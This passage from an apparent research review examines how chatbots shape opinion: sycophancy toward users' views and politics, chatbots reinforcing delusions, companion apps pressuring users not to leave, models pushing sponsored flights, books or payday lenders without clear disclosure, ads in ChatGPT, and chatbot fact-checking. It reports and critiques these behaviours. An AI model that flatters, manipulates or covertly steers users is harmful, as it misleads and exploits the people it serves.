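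The experiments had no neutral group, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. So we can't tell how much of the gap comes from agreement making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologise. A model that disapproved of everyone would be no better at showing who was right. But the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so they more often left out something a user would need to judge the dispute fairly.

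The researchers gave some people warm, human-sounding replies and others neutral, machine-like ones with the same verdict. The verdict affected these judgements, but tone made no detectable difference. People who believed a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, though it influenced them just as much.

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again for similar questions. OpenAI's users had rewarded sycophantic answers in April 2025.

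### Agreement with a political lean

A model can usually infer a user's political opinion without the user stating it. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for *ideological mimicry*, its term for a shift in a model's stance toward the position that the user's words suggest. The tests covered ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia.

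Some pairs of questions differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Among seven models with openly available weights, changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs. The rate for three closed commercial models was 4.2%. When these three had to pick from fixed answers, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. The two terms don't mean quite the same thing, so some of the change may be a reasonable response to a different question.

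Putting a political assumption into the question had a larger effect than changing its terms. Models answered a question about immigration differently when it included a remark about pressure on public services than when it included one about economic growth. On a five-point scale, opposing assumptions moved the models' stances 1.14 points apart on average, compared with 0.74 for opposing terms.

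The researchers also asked the same question while changing the description of the user. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education affected answers much less. Sycophancy was therefore still measurable in the models of late 2026, and its degree varied a lot among the newest ones. Differences between companies don't show whether sycophancy is falling over time, and these results can't be compared directly with the endorsement rates that Cheng and colleagues found in older models.

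The models didn't mimic both sides quite equally. Wording from the side that liberal users tend to favour moved their answers by 0.74 points compared with neutrally worded survey questions, while wording from the other side moved them by 0.23. When these shifts are split in the same way as the tram results, about 0.49 points follow the user's wording and about 0.26 favour the liberal side whatever the wording. This split is rough because the survey questions weren't exact neutral versions of the loaded ones.

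Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) looked for a political lean more directly in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They replayed 5,376 real debates from the website Debate.org to four Qwen and Llama models and recorded how often the models accepted the user's argument. By the fifth turn, the models had accepted arguments from 39.0% of left-wing users, 15.5% of right-wing users and 3.3% of radical right-wing users.

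To test whether the models were simply agreeing with left-wing positions, the researchers generated arguments in which users of every political orientation defended the same position. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it expands the state. The models were still 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-wing user's argument. When the position was conservative, they accepted it from 37.0% of left-wing users and 10.8% of radical right-wing users.

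In simulated debates where users chose their own side, acceptance rose between the first and fifth turns from 48.2% to 81.9% for left-wing users and from 8.8% to 18.6% for radical right-wing users. This shows both a tendency to give in to users who keep arguing and a preference for giving in to left-wing users. If deployed chatbots behave the same way, their agreement won't cancel out across a population, because users on one side will get more of it.

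Some of the gap might reflect better arguments, although human checkers had checked for comparable quality. Other language models also did most of the grading, and they could have the same political lean as the models they graded. Training data clearly matters. After further training on Wikipedia articles, Qwen3-8B showed a gap of 13.1 points between left-wing and right-wing users. After training on Grokipedia's articles on the same subjects, the gap was 1.2 points in the other direction.

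### When agreement doesn't change minds

Sycophancy may affect beliefs less than these results suggest. The main evidence for this is the voice experiment on feminism that Frantzi and colleagues ran with GPT-4o. They found sycophancy in 98% of the conversations where the model had no assigned position and in about 87% of those where it had one. People whose conversations were sycophantic felt the model was closer to their own views, enjoyed the conversation more and found the model more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more or less than other people's.

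The model's default push had the most effect on people who initially disagreed with it, so it was not simply confirming what people already thought. The model kept the same friendly manner whether or not it had good arguments, which Frantzi and colleagues call a "conversational poker face".

This evidence that sycophancy has no effect is weaker than it first appears. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked sycophancy, which leaves few to compare with the rest. The margin of error on sycophancy's estimated effect was about half a point on the eleven-point scale, more than the 0.37 points that the model moved people by default. The researchers also didn't assign sycophancy at random, so it may have been more common with certain kinds of people.

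Their definition also explains some of the difference from the other studies. They counted a conversation as sycophantic if the model agreed with the user or if it disagreed so gently that the user's position went largely unchallenged. This mixes substance with tone, and a polite model can still bring up facts that some users don't want to hear. Tone had no effect on judgements in the experiments on quarrels either. The verdict changed people's minds there, and the choice of examples did so in the number puzzle.

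### Reinforced delusions

The most serious cases involve people whose beliefs are losing touch with reality. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another man, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering them but kept going, as some of the warned users in the simulations did.

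Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports on an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional and even dangerous beliefs. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, some of which have led to lawsuits. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a broader study of real conversations, found that sycophantic validation was the most common way a chatbot might distort someone's view of reality, ahead of false precision. Users often sought out the distortion and built on it, and it tended to grow as the conversation went on.

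Collections of cases can't show how common the problem is. The best available estimate comes from the medical records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Clinicians there began the study after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, reports that the clinicians searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 and judged that chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients, or 0.013%.

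In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot had built up distorted ideas that the patient already had. In only three cases, it seemed to have set off symptoms in someone who had none. Seventeen of the patients were in their first episode of psychosis. The true number of cases is probably higher, since doctors can't record chatbot use they don't ask about. The records also can't prove that a patient would have done better without the chatbot.

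OpenAI's estimate is much larger. Irina Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, quotes the company's October 2025 figure that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. That figure includes people who were already ill and whom ChatGPT may not have affected, so it indicates how many vulnerable people an agreeable model might reach. The Vanderbilt figure is closer to a minimum for the harm among patients.

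OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and made responses that fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less common. The improvement is large by OpenAI's own measure, but it covers conversations with signs of distress, which may be absent when someone calmly explains a new theory of physics.

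### What users believe and what they want

The amplification view is about people's aims, which are different from their beliefs. The resident who suspects that tram projects run over budget probably wants to know whether they do. If the chatbot mostly cites projects that overspent, it supports the suspicion and leaves the resident further from an answer. Even the campaigner, who has chosen a side and wants help with it, is worse off if the chatbot praises fifty weak messages.

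Some people want agreement, as the users who sought out distortions evidently did. Batista and Griffiths also point out that in creative work, it is often right to match what the user has in mind. But participants in the experiments on quarrels often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They seem to have believed they were getting an independent judgement, and people who thought the adviser was more objective were more strongly affected by its agreement.

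Users' ratings are therefore a poor guide to their aims. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when they read it, usually before they could find out whether it was right. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users notice the consequences of a mistake. But a resident who never learns how many tram projects overspend could stay satisfied with the wrong answer for years.

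## Do commercial design choices make chatbots steer their users?

A company can optimise a chatbot for user approval, which helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but also for how long people stay, whether they come back and what they buy. Suppose the resident asks how to get to work once the tram opens. A chatbot could answer in two lines. It could also add a teaser to keep the resident reading, or recommend a taxi firm that pays for the mention, and a companion app might plead with them not to log off. These tactics push the resident toward something that earns the company money, regardless of what they wanted, though they don't take a side on the tram.

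### Longer conversations

A company that sells advertising gains from every extra conversation because it can show another ad. With a flat subscription, extra messages use computing power and bring in no extra revenue, so the company mainly wants the subscriber to renew. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* argues that the AI industry is now copying social media, which makes its money from attention.

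Commercial testing can push a chatbot strongly toward keeping people talking, even if nobody instructs it to or chooses that outcome. A company can test a change on a random share of its users and keep it if usage goes up. Suppose, hypothetically, that one change makes answers end with "There's one mistake most people make here. Want to hear it?", and conversations get 3% longer. Ten changes of that size would make them about a third longer (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34), and the company may have seen each change as making the chatbot more helpful. Users would notice only that answers keep ending with an offer to go on, which is sometimes useful.

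*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for *dark patterns*, designs that manipulate people against their own intentions, using 660 prompts meant to provoke them. The models, all now old, ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three of them also graded the replies. On the prompts about "user retention", 77% of replies showed the pattern. The rate ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

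The 77% figure is weak evidence of a commercial motive. The category covers attempts to befriend the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. The prompts were designed to elicit such attempts, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter them. The models also ran without the system prompts that companies use in their own products. Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 93%, although its developer earns nothing from longer chats when people run it on their own computers. A model could learn this behavior from human writing, or from raters who liked friendly answers.

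### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell an ongoing relationship with a chatbot that plays a friend or partner. Attachment is valuable to these companies because they lose many users over time, and those who stay bring in more money through subscriptions, paid extras and ads. The companies encourage attachment by giving the character a name, a personality and an affectionate way of writing. Some users became so attached that they reported something like grief when Replika removed erotic roleplay.

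People often say goodbye to an AI companion instead of just closing the app, which gives the app a chance to respond. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving.

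| App | Sold ads | Sold paid extras | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | yes | yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | yes | yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | no | yes | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | no | yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | yes | yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | no | no | 0% |

The apps and their replies were real, though the users were simulated. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay. Among the other five apps, the rate of clingy replies didn't closely follow the business model, since Chai sold ads and had the lowest rate. The audit also can't show that the companies wanted these replies. On Character.ai, users create the characters, so some of the clinginess may come from a character's script. That explanation doesn't work for Replika, because it offers a single companion and the researchers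 tested it with fresh profiles.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, sent a goodbye and got one of six replies. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Pleading, or pretending to grab the user by the arm, kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

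Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while the more forceful replies made people angry enough to write back. Enjoyment was not the reason people stayed. Among a sample of those who kept writing, 75% repeated that they were leaving.

In a second experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. It doesn't seem to depend on attachment, so an ordinary assistant could use it too. But the extra 80 seconds came in a single paid session, and the experiments didn't measure whether anyone came back, so they don't show a lasting habit.

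### Recommending what someone has paid for

A company can use its chatbot to sell its own products, or charge other companies for recommending theirs. DarkBench also tested for *brand bias*, where a model makes its developer or its developer's products look better than the competition. On average, brand bias appeared in 29% of replies to the relevant prompts. The rate was 64% for GPT-4 and 1% for Mistral 7B. The test can't show whether companies intended this, though Kran and colleagues conclude that some explicitly designed their models to favour their own products. GPT-4 may have praised OpenAI because much of its training text did, or because OpenAI's products were then among the best. Gemini, one of the three graders, also found less brand bias in Gemini models than the other two did.

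Sponsorship is easier to trace, because it can enter through the system prompt. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended a study by Wu and colleagues. They told each model it was a booking assistant on a travel site with three sponsoring airlines, then had a user ask for a flight to Mumbai. The model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or a similar one for $500–700. Ten open models recommended the expensive flight 47% of the time on average, with a range of 17% to 81%. GPT-4o did so 45% of the time.

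GPT-4o also brought up the sponsored airline in 79% of the conversations where the user had asked to book with a different one. In 71% of those, it didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship. In another test, the system prompt told models to promote payday lenders, and the user was in financial distress. The open models promoted a lender in 96% of their replies, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so every time.

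These prompts are artificial, so the results show what a travel site or lender could get a model to do, not what any real company does. Users can also protect themselves fairly easily. When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open models recommended the sponsored flight only 1% of the time. But users have to suspect a problem before they ask, and a person in debt won't learn from a table comparing payday lenders to avoid them all.

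Real shoppers are easy to steer too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 Americans who read ebooks choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
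|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbots swayed users mainly by arguing for sponsored books, and listing those books first made little difference. They gave sponsored books much longer descriptions and described the others flatly or with warnings. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these flat or cautionary descriptions. Labeling books as sponsored didn't reduce the effect by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because a label identifies the product but doesn't show that the advice is one-sided.

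The result supports the amplification view, with the model amplifying the shop's aims. The five models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ significantly. Without the instruction to persuade, they described sponsored and other books in much the same way, so they had no commercial bias of their own here.

It is less clear how much the steering harmed anyone. When offered a dollar instead of the book, about a third of people in every group kept the book. Among those the chatbot had tried to persuade, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points after they learned what had happened. Salvi and colleagues see this as a sign of genuine conviction. The steering may also have done little harm because the sponsored book was one of the five closest matches to the person's request. Steering someone to a flight at twice the price would harm them more.

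### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for US adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. By October, the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 businesses had bought them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) records that Google shows ads around its AI-written search summaries and, in some countries, inside them, while Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of ads.

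OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises "answer independence," meaning that ads don't influence answers, and says that ads appear separately with a label. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a design that fits this promise, in which one system writes the reply while another turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads. A language model trained for the purpose then uses the chat to select candidate ads, and an auction that takes relevance into account determines the winning ad.

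Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an outside audit in which Emma Lurie, Danaë Metaxa and others ran 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads, all clearly separate from the answers. Accounts set up to look poorer saw more ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by 2% for every extra $1,000 of household income, so an extra $20,000 would lower them by about a third (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). The audit didn't test whether ads change the answers.

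The closest thing to such a test comes from a vendor of search-marketing tools. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports that in 96.4% of placements, the answer didn't cite the advertiser as a source. Answers in Google's AI Mode cited the advertiser about three times as often, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. This is mildly reassuring about ChatGPT, but an answer can favour a company without citing it, and a good source may also happen to advertise. A proper test would involve asking the same shopping questions before and after a company starts advertising, from accounts with and without ads, and counting how often the answers recommend it. No outside group seems to have published one. A few advertisers, however, now get independent reports on brand safety from a measurement firm, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT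 Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (2026).

OpenAI reported in March that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. Trust would hold steady if the answers were independent of the ads, but also if they were biased and users didn't notice, as most of the ebook shoppers didn't. Keeping ads and answers on separate systems also prevents only direct influence by advertisers. If OpenAI ever chose between versions of its model partly by how much ad revenue they brought in, it could select one that leads people toward purchases without any advertiser being involved. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users have no way to check for this kind of tuning.

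Other parts of the policy have already changed. In February, OpenAI ruled out ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August OpenAI was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. SE Ranking found ads on 29% of its healthcare prompts. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click on an ad chat with a business-sponsored agent. Users choose to click, but the agent could then do what the persuasive chatbot did in the ebook shop, and a promise about ChatGPT's own answers wouldn't prevent it.

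### Do customers reward accuracy?

Commercial pressure can also discourage companies from letting their models mislead people, because misleading answers can drive customers away. A law firm that uses a model to check contracts loses money when the model is wrong, and it can switch to a competitor. Even users of a chatbot funded by advertising will stop asking for its advice if they don't trust it.

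Users say they would leave an app when they notice it manipulating them. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye and 74 after the companion pretended to grab the user's arm. But it was only 43 after "one more thing", the reply that had kept people longest. If people act on these intentions, competition would drive out the crude tactics but not the most effective one.

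The argument is strongest for subscriptions, especially those sold to businesses that rely on the answers themselves. It is weaker for individual subscribers, who often can't check an answer and tend to prefer agreeable ones. Some business customers also want the opposite. The travel site in the flight experiment would pay for a model that recommends its sponsors, so it would reward obedience to the operator, and its passengers would be worse off.

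When a chatbot carries ads, advertisers help pay for the answers its users read. *Advertising Will Change AI*, published by the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, warns that advertisers are a second customer and "the one with the real money". Advertisers aren't yet ChatGPT's main source of money. Its ads were bringing in about $1 billion a year at the end of August, according to EconoTimes, which is less than a dollar for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. For now, OpenAI would probably lose more by driving away subscribers than it could gain by letting advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers. That incentive weakens as ad revenue grows, and people who can't afford an ad-free plan have no subscription to cancel.

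Accuracy matters least to the sales of companion apps. Their customers pay for warmth, and a reply such as "I exist solely for you" is false but close to what the app advertises. A competitor that doesn't pressure users to stay may appeal to some customers, as Flourish presumably does. But Flourish sold neither ads nor paid extras when De Freitas and colleagues tested it, so it doesn't show that such an app can make money.

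## Do chatbots draw public opinion toward expert views?

The argument that law firms won't pay for inaccurate answers is also part of a more hopeful case for chatbots. If companies need accurate models to win such customers, and everyone else uses the same models, people who disagree about the facts may start getting the same, mostly accurate answers. Suppose half a town thinks the tram will cost £200 million, the other half thinks £600 million, and everyone asks a chatbot and gets the answer £350 million. If people believe the answer even a little, their estimates move closer together even though nobody set out to persuade them, and this happens whether or not the answer is right.

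### Converging and diverging media

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes between diverging and converging media. A *diverging* medium gives people more varied accounts of the world than they had before, so their views of reality move apart. The printing press did this in sixteenth-century Europe by helping Protestants spread their ideas and letting readers compare contradictory texts. Social media does it by showing each user different posts. A *converging* medium gives people more similar accounts, so their views move together. Matthews's main example is American television news from the 1950s to the 1990s, which three networks dominated. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of their newscasts.

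Matthews thinks chatbots are a converging medium too. Developers train them on very similar text, so they tend to describe the world in similar ways. A chatbot also behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it instructions or context, whereas a social media feed differs from person to person from the start. And a few companies supply most people, as the networks did when there were only three channels and a network gained little by being different.

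Matthews's example, in Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026), is an argument on X about the death of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in Minneapolis in January 2026. Elon Musk, Grok's owner, claimed that she had "tried to run people over". Someone asked Grok whether the video supported this, and its answer contradicted him. Matthews got similar answers from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and concluded that even a model trained by Musk doesn't end up with his politics.

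Later versions of Grok fit this conclusion less well. Grok 4.3 stood out as conservative in the Swedish audit, and Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always recommended opposite parties in the midterms. The models' political answers are now less alike than before, though they may still give similar accounts of what a video shows.

The comparison with television also suggests how convergence could end. When cable made room for more channels, Fox News and MSNBC succeeded by serving audiences the networks had neglected. Chatbot companies could do the same, and their users may already be sorting themselves by party. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found that people who asked Grok to check facts on X were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity, a rival chatbot.

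### Giving influence back to experts

In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts and editors to the public, including people who hold xenophobic views or believe in quack medicine. He calls language models "technocratising" because, he argues, they shift influence back toward expert opinion. Roper (2026) quotes Williams at length in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*

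Part of the reason is commercial, since a company that sells expert-level intelligence to everyone has little to gain from partisan or false answers, which can also damage its reputation or get it sued. Williams also thinks models are better than experts at explaining what experts know. Models can answer anyone's particular questions at any hour, without condescension, and people can concede a point in a private chat without public embarrassment.

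The debunking experiments support the point about knowledge more than the point about manners. GPT-4 lost most of its effect on conspiracy beliefs when it could not use evidence or reasoned counterargument.

In *Power to the laypeople!*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that AI will make expert authority less important. One of his examples is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and often treated his status as enough reason to dismiss criticism. Page's claim is compatible with Williams's, even though the two appear to disagree. A chatbot can spread what most researchers think while also helping people question an individual expert who demands to be believed.

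### The Financial Times simulation

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March 2026), John Burn-Murdoch reports that all the chatbots he tested nudged people away from extreme positions and toward moderate ones closer to expert opinion. Grok pulled users toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them toward the centre-left by similar amounts. The test used data from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

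James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch used language models in place of real users, some with beliefs taken from the survey, and had them discuss politics with the chatbots. Burn-Murdoch estimated each simulated user's new opinion as a weighted average of the user's starting position (80%) and the chatbot's answer (20%). Rosen-Birch objects that the study cited for these weights, the large *Science* experiment, tested models that researchers had told to persuade people.

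The objection is serious, because averaging alone can produce convergence. If two users start at 1 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each moves 20% of the way toward the chatbot's answer, a chatbot that answers 4 to both moves them to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 and 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.0. The gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 6.4. If the chatbot adapts to each user and answers 3 and 6, the gap still shrinks, to 7. It can grow only if the chatbot's two answers are further apart than the users were.

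So the simulation provides evidence that chatbots give partisans answers less extreme than their own views, but the size of the effect on those partisans is an assumption. The result held even when the chatbots knew the user's politics, so Rosen-Birch is wrong to say that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy. But the formula leaves out one way sycophancy works. In the formula, a chatbot that agrees with a user doesn't change that user's opinion, whereas people in the number puzzle became surer of their guesses when GPT-5.1 gave them examples that fitted.

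The comparison of six models with deliberative polls is the closest test with real people. It gives Williams some support, since the conversations tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls did. But the conversations didn't bring the parties' views closer together.

Moving people toward the political centre is also different from moving them toward expert views. On climate change, the expert view is close to one end of the political scale, so a model that nudged everyone toward the middle would move many people away from the expert view.

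### Do different people get the same answer?

Matthews's argument depends on chatbots giving much the same answer to people who disagree. The New York Times' *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections* (2026) describes an MIT project that documents what major AI systems tell people about elections, and reports that two users can get different answers. Several audits have found that answers vary with the user's politics, the wording of the question and, for some models, the language.

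The framing of a question can affect a chatbot's answer even without a political cue. *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (ScholarPeer, 2026) reports that six chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when the question presented it as already in place, but only about 34% of the time when it presented the same trade-off as new. If that applies to trams, chatbots would advise a town with a tram to keep it and a similar town without one not to build it. This tendency has a direction, but it doesn't favour expert views, since experts often recommend change.

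Different chatbots agree more about facts, though not as much as Matthews's example suggests. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed 52.6% of the time when rating the same posts on X in 2025. In 13.6% of cases, one rated a claim true and the other false. In the rest, they differed less sharply.

Agreement was higher in *Fact-check?*, where Wack and Warren (2026) studied requests to Grok from January and February 2026. They had Perplexity judge a sample of the same posts. When Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These figures exclude posts that Grok gave a mixed verdict, which are probably the most contested.

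### Grok as a fact-checker

Anyone on X can tag Grok or Perplexity under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault and colleagues counted more than 1.5 million such requests made in English between February and September 2025, mostly about politics, economics and current events.

To find out whether the answers matched expert judgement, the researchers had professional fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok's public account agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's developer interface did better. In a later version of the paper, which Wack and Warren cite, Grok 3 agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time on 188 posts, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

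Grok therefore agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other. But the experts disagreed with each other on about four posts in ten, which left little consensus for a chatbot to follow. The argument that chatbots spread expert opinion is stronger for subjects such as vaccine safety, where researchers largely agree. Vox reports several studies in which talking with a model about vaccines or climate change reduced people's doubts about the scientific consensus.

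Breaking news is harder, because experts may not have reached a view when people start asking. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes some failures during the larger war of 2026 and some accurate replies that cited professional fact-checkers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* advises particular caution about political claims and recommends connecting models to a curated database of evidence.

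It is hard even to say how often chatbots answer election questions incorrectly. News outlets published error rates just before the 2026 midterms, but The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026) points out that the rates came from different studies, which asked different questions in different months.

Chatbots have one advantage over human fact-checkers in that they often confirm true claims. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok rated 19,042 posts either true or false, and 51.4% of those were rated true. Only about 8% of professional fact-checkers' verdicts are "true", because fact-checkers mostly choose claims they suspect are false. Community Notes, in which X's users write corrections to posts, never displays a note saying that a post is accurate. Yet people are worse at recognising true news than false news, according to a review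 of 67 papers that Wack and Warren cite. A tool that answers whatever people ask can correct them when they doubt true claims as well as when they believe false ones.

Grok was also faster, typically replying within a minute, while the typical Community Note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. But only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, which gives readers little to check.

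### Do people ask, and do they believe the answers?

A June 2026 Pew survey that Werdmuller cites found that 42% of American adults use AI to ask questions. Many of these questions aren't about politics, and people who do ask about politics may not do so often. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 posts that tagged Grok in the spring of 2025, 17.8% of which asked it to verify something. More than three quarters of the users tagged it only once, and few other people saw its replies, so even accurate replies can't do much to create a shared reality.

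People seem to take a chatbot's verdict seriously. After Renault and colleagues showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by chatbots, the participants' beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking. However, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A chatbot with a partisan reputation may therefore have trouble bringing the two parties' beliefs closer together, even when it is accurate.

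An earlier experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed participants a popular model's judgements of political headlines. The model identified most false headlines correctly, but participants did not reliably become better at telling true headlines from false ones. According to PsyPost's summary, in some cases they trusted true headlines less and believed dubious ones more. The two experiments used different models and presented the models' answers differently, so it isn't clear whether the newer result reflects better models.

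### Political discussion on Reddit

People also use chatbots to help them write, and the evidence on this use suggests that views diverge. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by whether its phrases were more common in congressional speeches by Democrats or Republicans. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier.

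After the release, comments by liberals moved 0.003 points in the liberal direction, and comments by conservatives moved the same distance in the conservative direction. Most comments score close to zero, so the researchers calculate that this shift would move a typical liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became less hostile and less toxic. The researchers think sycophancy explains the polarisation, because comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they replied to. Echoing the post softened replies to opponents, but people reply more often to allies, and in those replies it reinforced a shared view.

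The polarisation result could be partly an artefact of the method. The researchers labelled commenters as liberal or conservative using comments from June to November 2021, and the comparison period began in September 2021, so the two overlapped by three months. Someone who posted a few unusually liberal comments that autumn would count as a liberal, and would probably post more typical ones over the winter. Liberals would then appear to become less liberal during the comparison year, and the next year would look more polarised by contrast, even if ChatGPT had no effect. The error would be largest among people who comment rarely, because a few unusual comments can determine their label. The researchers also found most of the polarisation in this group.

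It is also hard to tell which comments involved AI. For part of the analysis, the researchers counted as AI-assisted the 30% of comments that a detector rated least human, which is surely too many for ChatGPT's first three months. The fall in hostility doesn't depend on which comments were labeled AI-assisted, but something else that winter might have caused it. Wang and colleagues also stress that they measured what people posted, which can change even if their beliefs don't.

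If the result holds up, it is compatible with Matthews's theory. People on opposite sides of an issue may get the same answer when they ask a chatbot whether a claim is true. But someone who asks it to improve a reply gets help saying what they already meant, which fits the amplification view.

### Agreement without accuracy

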